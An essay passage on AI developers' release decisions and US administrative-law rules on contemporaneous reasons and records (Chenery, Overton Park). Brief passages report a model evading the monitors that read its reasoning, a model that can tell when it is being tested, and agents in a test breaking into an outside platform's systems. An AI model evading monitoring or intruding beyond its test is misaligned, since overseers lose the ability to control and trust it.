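# Contemporaneous Records and After-the-Fact Reasons in AI Release Decisions

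## How AI release decisions are made and how courts review official ones

A release decision is an AI developer's decision to make a model, or a particular version of it, available to users or to withhold it. For the most capable systems, called frontier models, the developer mostly follows its own procedure and explains the result in its own words. American government agencies face closer scrutiny. When an agency approves a drug or drops a safety standard, people harmed by the decision can often challenge it in court, where a judge examines the reasons the agency gave at the time and the evidence it had. Courts have spent about eighty years working out how to treat reasons that agencies offer only after a decision. Outsiders who try to judge an AI company's release face much the same problem, though it is an open question whether the courts' answers suit it.

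### From training to system card

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it must do before releasing a model that has them. The first appeared in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that twelve companies had frameworks by December 2025 and that nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a deployment. Companies began writing these policies voluntarily, but California now requires large developers to have them.

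Frameworks change, sometimes quickly. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, lists eight versions of its framework between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from the last three months. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped an earlier commitment to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anyone checking a release against a framework therefore needs the version in force on the day of the release.

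OpenAI's process is the easiest to follow because the company names the people and documents involved at each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. Models at both levels need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the Critical level, because of its hacking ability. The launch put the procedure under some strain.

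Training is the first stage, and it has no clear end point. Developers can test saved copies of a model while training continues, so they may find a reason to hold it back long before it is finished. OpenAI announced at an early stage that its preliminary tests of Astra could not rule out the Critical level. In *Path to Astra* (2026), a September 1 post, OpenAI reported that it had since delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. It had also paused some training for two weeks after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The public knows about these decisions and the reasons for them because OpenAI chose to post about them.

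Every model under the framework then goes through formal automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. If the company needs more evidence, it can order slower work, such as attempts by human experts to draw out the dangerous capability or studies by outside evaluators. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, rather than the one customers will get, and run it at its highest settings to learn what a determined attacker could extract.

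The results that go into a Capabilities Report already involve judgment. OpenAI treats test scores as indications and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by weighing all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests. Astra scored 100% on one existing test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the test material had leaked into the model's training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also had experts set Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and the model broke both. OpenAI concluded from all of this that Astra had reached the Critical level. Outsiders can read that account, but OpenAI's promise to the public covers the scope and results of its testing, not the Capabilities Report itself.

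The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders appointed by the company's top management for one-year terms. For a model that has reached a threshold, the group also considers a Safeguards Report, which sets out the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work, how much risk remains and where the evidence is limited. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose different conditions. It must give management a rationale with its recommendation. If the arguments for and against a release are ever written down together beforehand, it is probably at this stage. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary, subject to limits for sensitive material, but the public has no right to request one.

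The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, accepts any remaining risk, and may act without the group's participation. The board can reverse the decision. In an update on its safety practices, OpenAI said management would brief the board's safety committee on safety evaluations for major releases.

The framework's promise to keep an internal record covers the advisers' reasoning, but not the reasoning of whoever makes the decision. A chief executive might follow the advice for the advisers' reasons or because a competitor is about to launch, and a record of the advice alone would not show which. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that the company wrote to meet new legal requirements, partly fills this gap. OpenAI says there that it documents why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable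 conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. It does not say when it writes the justification down.

The developer then releases the model, often in stages. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organizations, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers due to get access within days. Anthropic has released a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser ones. A developer may therefore need to give more than one reason for a release, since a reason that justifies access for a few hundred security professionals may not justify access for everybody.

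The last document in the sequence, and the one outsiders know best, is the system card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, its safeguards and often the case for releasing it. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for deployment decisions on major releases, though it reserves the right to redact or summarize. The AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) notes that one company may use the term for a document about the design of a whole product and another for one about a family of models and the decision to release them. It also cautions that developers usually write these cards about their own systems, so a card can disclose the basis of a decision without proving the decision correct. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe adoption of system cards as uneven.

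A system card can also change after launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, the day of the release, and its change log records edits on September 9, 22 and 29. Some edits corrected numbers or added appendices on other products. The September 9 edits were more relevant to the argument for release because they expanded the discussion of what OpenAI's alignment tests (tests of whether the model behaves as its makers intend) could not establish. The card's opening summary now includes a sentence about the limits that arise when a model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a nearly identical summary posted separately on launch day, does not include that sentence. OpenAI deserves credit for keeping a dated log, because without one a reader in October would have had little chance of telling launch-day reasoning from later reasoning.

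Anthropic gives its reasons in system cards, which it publishes with new models, and in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The Risk Report covers all its public models and weighs their risks against their benefits more fully. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide any release plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

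*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, points out that Risk Reports let Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high even as it decides to proceed. Launch announcements are usually less candid. But reports and releases follow different schedules, so a model can ship before the Risk Report that covers it. Anthropic partly makes up for this by promising a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed.

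Outsiders see the framework before the decision and the system card at about the time of launch. They see little of the communication between the testers, the advisers and the executive who approved the release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly concluded that, without more binding commitments or independent oversight, people outside the companies have a limited basis for assessing whether the industry's current practices are adequate.

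### What a court asks of an agency

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the general terms on which federal agencies make rules and decide cases, and on which people can challenge the results in federal court. It directs judges to set aside an agency's action if they find it "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion," or otherwise contrary to law. Lawyers call this the arbitrary-or-capricious test. Courts have read into this test a requirement that the agency examine the relevant evidence and give an explanation that connects the evidence to its choice.

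For example, in 1981 the federal highway safety agency scrapped a rule that would have required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It had concluded that carmakers would mostly install detachable automatic belts, and that it could not count on enough people leaving them attached. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had not explained why it would not require airbags alone, which would have avoided the problem with detachable belts. The Court sent the matter back without holding that airbags were worth the money, and in 1984 the Department of Transportation issued a new rule with a new explanation.

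Judges stop at the reasoning because Congress gave the choice itself to the agency. A judge who struck down a rule merely because she would have written a different one would be taking that choice for herself, usually with less expertise. She cannot rerun the crash tests. She can notice that an explanation skips an obvious alternative or contradicts the evidence it cites. The test is therefore both stricter and looser than a test of correctness. A sensible decision with a bad explanation can go back to the agency for another try, a step that lawyers call remand, while a decision that many experts think mistaken can survive if the agency faced the evidence and explained itself. (Questions about what a statute means are different; there the court does decide who is right.)

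Two further rules determine which reasons and evidence count. Under the reasons rule, from the Supreme Court's *Chenery* decisions of the 1940s, a court upholds an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Under the record rule, from the *Overton Park* case of 1971, a court reviews the decision on the whole file before the decision-maker at the time.

When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and that in some tests it could evade the systems that read its reasoning for signs of misbehavior. The same day, OpenAI gave at least a partial answer to these concerns, saying that the evasions came largely from tests in which the testers had told the model to evade, and that in other tests Astra was less likely than the older model to break safety restrictions. If OpenAI had instead first given that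 answer on September 22, after critics complained, a reviewer applying these rules would have to decide whether to count it.

The answer would be just as true on the later date, so a reviewer who wants to know whether Astra is safe to use should still read it. The date matters much more if the reviewer wants to know whether OpenAI had thought about monitoring before it released the model, because people can nearly always find a decent reason for something they have already done. Late publication would not prove neglect, since the same answer might have been in the Safety Advisory Group's papers since August, and only someone who could see those papers would know.

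The reasons rule and the record rule bind federal agencies, and OpenAI and its competitors are private companies. A court that applied the rules to a developer's release decision would have a starting point, but nobody can challenge such a decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. Holding a developer to either rule therefore relies on an analogy, which has an obvious weakness. An agency owes the public an explanation because it exercises power lent by Congress, whereas a company deciding to sell its own product exercises no such power.

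## The rule that a decision stands on the reasons given for it at the time

The reasons rule comes from a dispute over stock in a utility company. The company's managers won in the Supreme Court in 1943 and lost there in 1947, on the same facts, because the government agency opposing them had changed its explanation.

### The *Chenery* cases

In the 1930s the Federal Water Service Corporation was a holding company that owned water, gas and electric companies. Under a 1935 law meant to simplify such holding companies, it needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reorganize. The SEC objected to the managers' first three plans because they gave part of the new company to holders of the Class B stock, through which the managers controlled the old one. A fourth plan, filed in March 1940, gave the Class B holders nothing and gave the preferred stockholders nearly all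 of the new company.

Between November 1937 and June 1940, the managers bought 12,407 of the 159,269 preferred shares for themselves through brokers, and they admitted doing so to protect their position in the company. They paid about $328,000 for shares that the fourth plan would have turned into new stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC found no fraud and conceded that the price was fair. It still refused to let the managers convert their shares as other holders could, and approved the plan only after an amendment made them give up the shares at cost plus 4% interest.

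The SEC explained this in its order by comparing the managers to trustees, whom courts had long forbidden to trade in the property they look after. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority that courts had never imposed such a ban on corporate managers merely because they were managers. The SEC's lawyers also argued that the agency knew from long experience that managers' buying is dangerous even when each purchase is fair, because managers control the timing and course of a reorganization. Frankfurter agreed that the SEC could have acted on considerations like these. But it had not relied on them in its order, so he would not uphold the order on them, and the case went back to the agency. In a letter three days before the decision, Frankfurter (1943) had asked Justice Stanley Reed, one of the three dissenters, where the SEC had found that these managers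 profited by taking advantage of their position.

The SEC took no new evidence. It reaffirmed its earlier order in February 1945, as the federal appeals court in Washington recounted in *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (1946). This time the commissioners themselves explained the danger. Managers influence dividends, accounting and the market price. They also draft the reorganization plan, can amend it at any time, and may learn early what the SEC thinks of it. A manager who is buying stock therefore has a motive and the means to keep the price low. Since nobody could realistically prove that a particular manager had resisted the temptation, the SEC would deny the profit whether or not he had acted in good faith. The appeals court sided with the managers again, but the Supreme Court upheld the SEC in 1947. The winning argument was close to the one the SEC's lawyers had offered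 the first time, but now the commissioners had made it themselves.

Lawyers also cite the 1947 decision for a separate holding, that the SEC could announce a principle against managers' trading while deciding this case, even though it had no general rule against such trading when the managers bought their shares. In another letter of January 1943, Frankfurter had agreed with the chief justice that a general rule would have created "a totally different situation," but he preferred only to hint at this in his opinion, in case the SEC took it as an invitation to write one. Courts are still working out how freely agencies may choose between general rules and individual decisions. In *NicQuid v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not use individual denials to impose an across-the-board test on flavored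 e-cigarettes. The reasons rule applies whichever form an agency uses to make policy.

### What the rule requires

The Supreme Court gave the standard statement of the rule in 1947. When only an agency may make a decision, a court must judge it "solely by the grounds invoked by the agency." If those grounds are inadequate, the court may not uphold the decision on better grounds of its own.

The grounds for a decision must come from the officials who have the power to make it, not from judges or the agency's lawyers. In *Burlington Truck Lines v. United States* (1962), the Court refused to accept lawyers' "post hoc rationalizations" on appeal, which is why lawyers use that phrase for after-the-fact reasons. The Court also said in *Burlington* that a discretionary order can be upheld only on the basis the agency gave in the order itself, and it quoted that line in *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023).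 The agency must also state that basis clearly enough that a court does not have to guess at it.

When the grounds fail, the court usually orders a remand and does not order the opposite result.

Appeals courts do not apply this rule to trial courts. An appeals court that thinks a trial judge reached the right result for the wrong reason will uphold the judgment, since it would be wasteful to send the case back for the judge to enter the same judgment on a ground the appeals court could have stated itself. Frankfurter thought agency decisions were more like questions for a jury. If a case depends on a fact that only a jury may find, and no jury has found it, the appeals judges cannot find it themselves, however obvious the answer looks.

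Courts judge the quality of an agency's reasons separately, under the arbitrary-or-capricious test. Frankfurter wrote that the SEC did not have to explain itself in any particular way or "with artistic refinement." Suppose a food agency bans an additive and says only that an earlier court ruling obliges it to, when no such ruling exists. Its lawyers then bring the court solid studies showing that the additive causes cancer. The ban may well be right, and the studies are an excellent reason for it, but the court should send the matter back because the officials never relied on those studies. If the officials had instead relied on a single worthless study when they issued the ban, their lawyers could defend that study in court without breaking the reasons rule, but they would probably lose anyway because the decision was arbitrary.

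Similarly, a model may be safe to release even though the reason its developer gave for releasing it was wrong.

### Why courts follow it

Frankfurter's main justification for the rule was that Congress had given the SEC, not the courts, the job of deciding what was fair to investors. A judge who upholds the SEC's order on a ground of her own makes that decision for the agency, even though she rules in its favor.

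*Calcutt* shows how that favor can go wrong. Harry Calcutt ran a bank in Michigan whose biggest borrower, a group of 19 family-owned businesses, stopped paying its loans in 2009 while owing $38 million. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a banking regulator, found that he had mishandled the loans and concealed the problems, so it barred him from banking and fined him $125,000. An appeals court then found that the FDIC had used the wrong legal test for whether he caused the bank's losses. Under the right test, he was responsible for a $30,000 write-off and only part of another $6.4 million in losses, and not for the bank's investigative, auditing and legal costs. Two of the three judges upheld the penalties anyway because they thought the evidence supported them. The Supreme Court reversed because the FDIC could choose whether and how severely to punish Calcutt, and it had never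 considered what he deserved for the shorter list of harms.

The argument from power is a strong objection to late reasons supplied by judges and a fairly strong one to those supplied by lawyers. It is less convincing when the officials themselves supply the late reason. If every SEC commissioner had sworn in 1943 that the dangers of managers' trading justified the order, the right people would have given the reason, and the only objection would have been that they gave it late. To explain why timing matters, a defender of the rule needs to appeal to accountability or to how officials behave before they decide.

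The accountability argument is that an official should have to put their name to the judgment. Frankfurter wrote that the SEC's order needed a "responsible finding" to support it, and that it was not enough that the SEC could have made one. With such a finding, the people affected know which claim to dispute and Congress knows whom to question. Daniel Walters (2020), in *Why Proceduralism Won't Save Us from Trump*, mentions that the legal scholar Kevin Stack goes further, treating the rule as foundational to the rule of law in government agencies.

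The reasons rule by itself, though, will not expose officials who write down a respectable reason and act on another. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting in 1947, had a different complaint, that because the SEC had declined to adopt a general rule about managers' trading, its reasons for punishing one set of managers and sparing the next would stay "locked in its own breast." The reasons rule does reliably give the public the reason officials were prepared to defend when they acted, and critics can at least hold them to it if the facts turn out differently.

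The other argument for the rule is that it encourages officials to think before they act, because their lawyers cannot supply new reasons later. According to Walters, agencies have learned this so well that the rule usually plays little part in lawsuits. If he is right, most of its benefit lies in decisions that nobody challenges on this ground. The argument does not depend on an act of Congress. It also applies to AI companies, because an executive who expects to be able to explain a release afterwards is just as tempted to skip the thinking.

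The law professor Nicholas Bagley is more skeptical about how much strict enforcement adds. In *A Small Step to a Better APA* (2025), he argues that agencies would behave much as they do now if courts excused somewhat more mistakes. Officials would be foolish to count on lawyers to salvage a defective rule years later, and they have other reasons to do the job properly, such as protecting their credibility and staying out of court. Bagley still wants courts to review agencies assertively, but he argues that the prospect of review may be the main thing that keeps agencies careful, however courts treat a particular mistake. Neither he nor Walters measures the effect, so the discipline argument rests on plausible guesses about how officials think.

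Holding agencies to their stated reasons also has drawbacks. Justice Hugo Black, who led the dissenters in 1943, thought the SEC had already explained itself clearly and that more words would hardly help. He warned that demands for detailed findings could bog agencies down in minutiae and give judges a discreet way to interfere with policy.

### The same decision with better paperwork

Black also predicted that the SEC could satisfy the Court by changing only the form of its decision. He was right, and the managers eventually lost the case they thought they had won. Jackson, whose dissent Frankfurter joined, wrote that the 1947 decision made judicial review "a hopeless formality" for people who go to court. He was especially scornful of the majority for deferring to the SEC's experience with a problem that, by the majority's own account, the agency had never faced.

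Walters found the same weakness in a more recent dispute over DACA, the program that protects from deportation some immigrants who came to the United States as children. In June 2020 the Supreme Court set aside the Trump administration's decision to end the program, because the administration had not adequately justified that decision when it made it. The following month the acting secretary of homeland security, Chad Wolf, issued a new memorandum that closed the program to new applicants, restricted travel abroad and tightened renewals, but postponed the decision on whether to end it. He gave far fuller policy reasons than his predecessors had. Walters expected the new policy to survive in court, since the bar "never really was" high, and concluded that little prevents a determined administration from achieving its goals.

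The Supreme Court rejected this objection in 1947. In 1943 it had held only that the SEC's stated grounds could not support the agency's order. The SEC still had to decide whether the managers should get their stock. A court that barred the agency from reaching the same result would be making the agency's choice for it, which the reasons rule exists to prevent.

That legal answer is sound, but it won't comfort someone who wanted a different outcome. A more practical answer is that remand takes time, and the people and circumstances behind a decision can change in the meantime. In November 2020 a federal judge ruled that Wolf had not lawfully held his office when he issued the memorandum, and the Biden administration, which took over two months later, kept DACA. The better reason may also commit officials to something they would rather not defend, such as a policy they had previously presented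 as a legal obligation.

Still, the objection is largely right about an agency whose leaders stay the same and have no doubts about the decision. The SEC reached the same decision two years later, with no new facts. The reasons rule will often fail to stop bad decisions, because it mainly produces better explanations.

### When a court can skip the remand

Three years after the first *Chenery* decision, Congress told courts reviewing agencies to take "due account" of the rule of prejudicial error, under which a court overlooks mistakes that did no harm, which lawyers call harmless errors. Sending a decision back looks pointless if the agency is certain to do the same thing again, but a judge who asks whether the agency would have reached the same result anyway comes very close to making the decision herself.

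For decades courts mostly avoided the problem. Bagley found that every federal appeals court excused some agency errors despite *Chenery*, most often in immigration and disability cases, where the decisions were sometimes poor but the claimants' cases were often plainly weak. In 2009 the Supreme Court held in *Shinseki v. Sanders* that courts should apply the same harmless-error rule to agencies as in ordinary civil cases, and it did not mention *Chenery*. In *Calcutt* it took nearly the opposite position and did not mention harmless error. It allowed that remand may be unnecessary when there is "not the slightest uncertainty" about the outcome, but said it had applied this exception only narrowly, such as when the law required the agency to act as it did.

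Both lines of cases were at issue in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). The FDA had told e-cigarette makers that their marketing plans, which described how they would keep their products away from minors, would be "critical" to their applications. It then rejected two companies' flavored products without looking at the plans. The FDA accepted for the appeal that this was an error but called it harmless, because it had since examined practically identical plans from other companies and turned those companies down too. The Fifth Circuit disagreed. It read *Calcutt* to mean that a court can skip remand only when the law would have required the agency to reach the same result.

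A unanimous Supreme Court held that this reading was too broad. A court may also not need to remand when only one of an agency's many findings is unsound and the mistake clearly did not affect the decision. By the same logic, a wrong number in a system card would matter little if the developer had plenty of other evidence and nobody had relied on that number.

But the Supreme Court did not accept the FDA's position either, which was that challengers should have to prove that an error had a "substantial bearing" on the decision. The Court worried that a generous harmless-error rule could displace the remand rule entirely. It preferred a formula Judge Henry Friendly proposed in 1969, under which a court should generally send a decision back when the agency rested it on a reason that fails, even if there is a strong possibility that the agency will reach the same result by another route. The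 Court also noted that the FDA had found no earlier case in which the justices excused a misunderstanding of the law because a later agency decision showed that the result would have been the same.

Bagley was pleased that the Court had retreated from *Calcutt*, but that last remark puzzled him. The FDA's mistake was to go back on what it had said about the marketing plans, and no statute had required it to read them. He asked what the Fifth Circuit was supposed to do now, "Embrace *Chenery*, but not too tightly?" The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) also called the limits of harmless error unclear. The Supreme Court had returned the question to the Fifth Circuit, and the legal news service Mealey's reported in *E-Liquid Companies Prepare New FDA Challenge After Partial High Court Loss* (2025) that the two companies had asked all of that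 court's judges to hear it.

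## The rule that review rests on the whole record of the decision

An agency can give a reason on time and still be wrong, so a court also has to compare the reason with the evidence. The record rule limits the court to the evidence the decision-maker had at the time. In the Administrative Procedure Act, Congress told judges to review "the whole record" but did not define the phrase. Lawyers' interpretation of it comes mostly from a dispute over a highway in Memphis.

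### A highway through a park

Overton Park covered 342 acres near the center of the city, with a zoo, a nine-hole golf course, an outdoor theater and 170 acres of forest. Tennessee planned to use federal money to run six lanes of Interstate 40 through it, which would cut the zoo off from the rest of the park and destroy 26 acres. In 1966 and again in 1968, Congress had forbidden the secretary of transportation to fund a highway through a public park unless there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative and the plan did everything possible to limit the harm.

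Secretary Alan Boyd approved the route in April 1968. His successor, John Volpe, announced final approval of the route and design in November 1969. Neither explained why the road could not go around the park or be designed to do less damage. Residents and conservation groups sued, arguing among other things that the department had simply gone along with the Memphis City Council. The government replied with affidavits, sworn statements prepared for the lawsuit, to show that Volpe had made the decision himself and had good grounds for it. Two lower courts accepted the affidavits and refused to let the challengers question a former highway administrator who had taken part in the decision.

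In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, Justice Thurgood Marshall (1971) wrote for the Supreme Court that the affidavits gave after-the-fact reasons, which courts had traditionally found an inadequate basis for review. They were also not the record that Congress had told judges to examine. The department had a file on the highway, but the judges had never seen it. The Court sent the case back to the trial court in Memphis for a review based on "the full administrative record that was before the Secretary" when he decided.

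The Environmental Law Reporter's comment *Supreme Court construes Parkland Statutes and delineates role of courts* (1971), published that month, argued that an official's own word is a poor test because many agencies are committed to a mission such as building highways. An official who writes an affidavit already knows what the critics have said and which facts would answer them, and so has more opportunity to tailor it than the official who compiled a file in 1969 had.

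### What the Court did not require

In *Overton Park*, Marshall held that Volpe had not needed to make formal findings, meaning a written statement of the facts he had found and the conclusions he drew from them, because no statute required it. Marshall did say that Volpe's failure to explain his decision made review harder. The department began to require formal findings for parkland in October 1970, almost a year after Volpe's approval, but the Court declined to send the case back to him because of the new requirement.

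The government did lose some protection by not making findings. Courts usually avoid questioning officials about how they reached a decision. If the officials made findings at the time, a challenger who wants to question them must first make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior." Volpe had made none, so Marshall allowed the trial judge to have him and his staff testify. Marshall also allowed Volpe to write findings now, although a late explanation would be partly an after-the-fact reason and had to be "viewed critically." The Environmental Law Reporter interpreted this second option as a way for Volpe to avoid testifying. Officials who don't want to be questioned therefore have a personal incentive to record their reasons when they make a decision.

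Justice Hugo Black, joined by Justice William Brennan, wanted to send the whole matter back to Secretary Volpe. Apart from some late statements that seemed to come from the government's lawyers, Black found "not one word" to show that Volpe had tried to obey Congress. Justice Harry Blackmun was more forgiving. He thought the file was so thin because several officials had worked on the Memphis route for over a decade, mostly before the parkland laws existed.

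Later courts have moved closer to Black's remedy. Gavoor and Platt's *Administrative Records and the Courts* (2018) cites *Florida Power & Light v. Lorion* (1985), in which the Supreme Court said that a decision the record does not support should go back to the agency except in rare circumstances.

### What the trial judge found

The government took until July 1971 to assemble its file. Judge Bailey Brown (1972), in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park, Inc. v. Volpe*, then heard evidence for 25 days and admitted 240 exhibits. He also admitted testimony that Volpe had given lawyers under oath in August 1971, but Volpe never wrote formal findings.

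Brown found the evidence "overwhelming" that Volpe had not considered other routes, although Volpe remembered doing so. No document in the file showed that he had weighed an alternative, and the assistant secretary who often advised him on parkland testified that nobody had asked him to look for one. The government's lawyer had told the Supreme Court that Volpe approved only the design. The press release announcing the decision quoted the assistant secretary saying that options were few, "mainly because the route of the highway had previously been determined."

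Brown concluded that Volpe had thought his predecessor's approval, and the land already bought and cleared, left him no real choice. Brown did not accuse Volpe of lying, and Volpe may well have been sincere in 1971, but less than two years after the decision, his memory of it was already less reliable than a press release.

Brown also found that if Volpe had considered the route at all, he must have applied the wrong test. The department believed it could balance damage to the park against cost and convenience, but the Supreme Court had held that parkland came first unless the alternatives posed truly unusual problems. Volpe swore that he would have chosen the park route under the correct test too, though he did not say that he had applied it in 1969.

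The government argued that sending the case back was pointless if the record could support the route. Brown disagreed because the record could reasonably support a decision for or against it. The challengers' preferred route followed a creek and a railroad to the north. Planners had studied and rejected a similar route in the 1950s, but its drawbacks were not so great that a secretary had to reject it. Brown upheld the design, however, because the record showed that Volpe had compared the alternatives, including a covered tunnel that would have cost another $50 million and created drainage and ventilation problems.

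In January 1973 Volpe reconsidered the route and rejected it. He now had the trial transcript, a transcript of new public hearings and a 457-page environmental study, and he overruled his own highway officials, who had recommended the park route six days earlier. Unlike the SEC in *Chenery*, he reached a different decision the second time. The fuller record can't fully explain the change, though, because Volpe was also applying the Supreme Court's stricter test and new environmental laws.

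That April, Brown (1973), again in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park, Inc. v. Volpe*, sent the matter back a second time. Volpe had said only that he could not rule out a feasible and prudent alternative. Brown thought Volpe had to find that one existed and identify it, so that Tennessee could challenge him. The litigation went on, but nobody built the highway through the park.

### What belongs in the record

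According to Gavoor and Platt, few agencies compile the record while making a decision, and many search for the relevant documents only after somebody sues. The records they cite range from 761 pages to more than a million. They also point out that the Supreme Court had never defined "the whole record," so lower courts have had to work out the details.

In 2013, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, said the record for a rulemaking should include whatever the agency considered. It defined this as material that someone with real responsibility for the rule reviewed to judge whether it mattered. That includes a document the employee read and disagreed with, even if the agency never relied on it, but not one the employee merely came across in a drawer.

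The rule depends on including unfavorable material, because an agency that could submit only the studies it liked would nearly always look reasonable. The Senate committee that reported on the 1946 Act likewise warned that evidence one side leaves out may weaken or destroy that side's case.

Senior officials read only a fraction of what their staff read, so courts also have to decide whether material that only the staff read belongs in the record. In *Thompson v. United States Department of Labor*, Judge Boochever (1989) included in the record everything the decision-makers "directly or indirectly considered." Blaine Thompson, a security captain at an Arizona nuclear plant, had complained that his employer punished him for reporting a problem, and the two sides settled. Their lawyers deliberately did not say whether the settlement would dismiss his case "with prejudice," which could have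 blocked related claims later. The secretary of labor approved the settlement but added those words. The lawyers' letters showed that the omission was deliberate, but the department's hearing judge, who had received them, did not pass them on to the secretary.

The department argued that the letters were outside the record. The appeals court included them in the record, mainly because Thompson had sent them to the secretary when asking for a second look, and the secretary had considered them before refusing. The court still looked at what the secretary had in front of him, but it included everything up to his final answer.

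Gavoor and Platt object that nobody knows what it means to consider a document "indirectly." They would count only what the people working on a decision actually and directly considered. They describe a 2017 order in the DACA litigation in which a judge gave the Department of Homeland Security ten days to produce emails, notes and other materials considered by the secretary or by anyone who had advised her. The Supreme Court blocked the order by five votes to four, then set it aside because the trial judge should have dealt with a different question first. The complaint about burden is fair, but a rule that ignored what the staff read would be worse, because an agency head could shrink the record to two pages by asking for a two-page summary.

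### Adding to it later

Courts are stricter about evidence that the agency never had. In 1967 a group of businesspeople applied to open a bank in Hartsville, South Carolina. The comptroller of the currency, who licenses national banks, refused them twice. In his second letter he said he could not reach a favorable conclusion about the need for a new bank, and he listed the deposits of five institutions already serving the area. An appeals court found this too vague to review and ordered a trial, where both sides would present evidence and a judge would make his own findings.

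In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial was a mistake. A reviewing court should focus on "the administrative record already in existence, not some new record" made in front of the judge. If the comptroller's explanation was inadequate, the court could ask him for a fuller one, through affidavits or testimony, but it could not hear new arguments about whether Hartsville needed a bank.

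The same restriction applies to challengers. Gavoor and Platt describe a company, Axiom, that lost a military health contract to Lockheed Martin and wanted to add to the record affidavits it had created for its lawsuit. The trial judge let both sides submit whatever they liked and ruled for Axiom. An appeals court reversed her because she had never determined that the existing record was insufficient for her to review the decision.

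A party has a better chance if the agency had the document but left it out of the record. Lawyers call adding such a document completing the record, as opposed to supplementing it with something new. The challenger usually has to identify the document, say when it reached the agency and who received it, and give solid grounds for thinking that officials considered it. The file itself may help, for example if it cites a missing report or contains conclusions nobody could have reached without other data. Challengers also find missing documents through public records requests.

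Gavoor and Platt would go little further than that. Many courts also admit outside evidence for limited purposes, and Boochever listed two: to explain the background and to check whether the agency overlooked something important. If the agency did, the court should return the case to it and not weigh the new evidence itself. Brown had let the challengers' experts testify about other Memphis routes partly for this kind of reason. If they had shown him an obviously better route that was missing from the file, he would have had grounds to doubt that the department had looked for alternatives in good faith.

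### Advice the agency can keep back

The largest gap in the whole record is the agency's internal debate over what to do. Under the deliberative process privilege, agencies may withhold documents that were written before a decision and contain opinions, recommendations or debate about it. Courts want junior officials to be able to tell their superiors that a plan is foolish without worrying that the criticism will become public. They also worry that the public will mistake an argument that officials raised and dropped for the agency's real reason.

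In many courts, an agency does not even have to say what it has withheld. In *BMBP v. Jeffries* (2024), an environmental group challenged a Forest Service plan to replace diseased trees around Walton Lake, Oregon. The Ninth Circuit held that deliberative documents are generally not part of the record unless the agency has acted improperly or in bad faith, so the Forest Service did not have to list them. In ordinary lawsuits, a party that withholds privileged documents normally provides such a list. EDRM's *Documents Withheld Under Deliberative Privilege* (2024) describes the idea behind these lists as "trust, but verify" and reports that the court thought it out of place when judges review an agency.

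The group's lawyers announced in Jenner & Block's *Petition Urges SCOTUS to Address Whether Agencies May Unilaterally Exclude "Deliberative" Documents* (2024) that they had asked the Supreme Court to take up the question. They have a good point, because an agency that decides for itself which documents are deliberative, and does not list them, can withhold a damaging study along with the candid memos. A challenger who can see neither will struggle to prove bad faith. The need for candor is a decent argument for keeping the memos private, but listing their dates and authors would hardly stop anyone from writing candidly.

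The privilege for advice given before a decision would matter a great deal if anyone applied the record rule to AI companies. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation is such advice. A developer that adopted both the rule and the privilege could hand over every test result but withhold the document in which its own experts said whether to release the model.

### Trusting the agency's file

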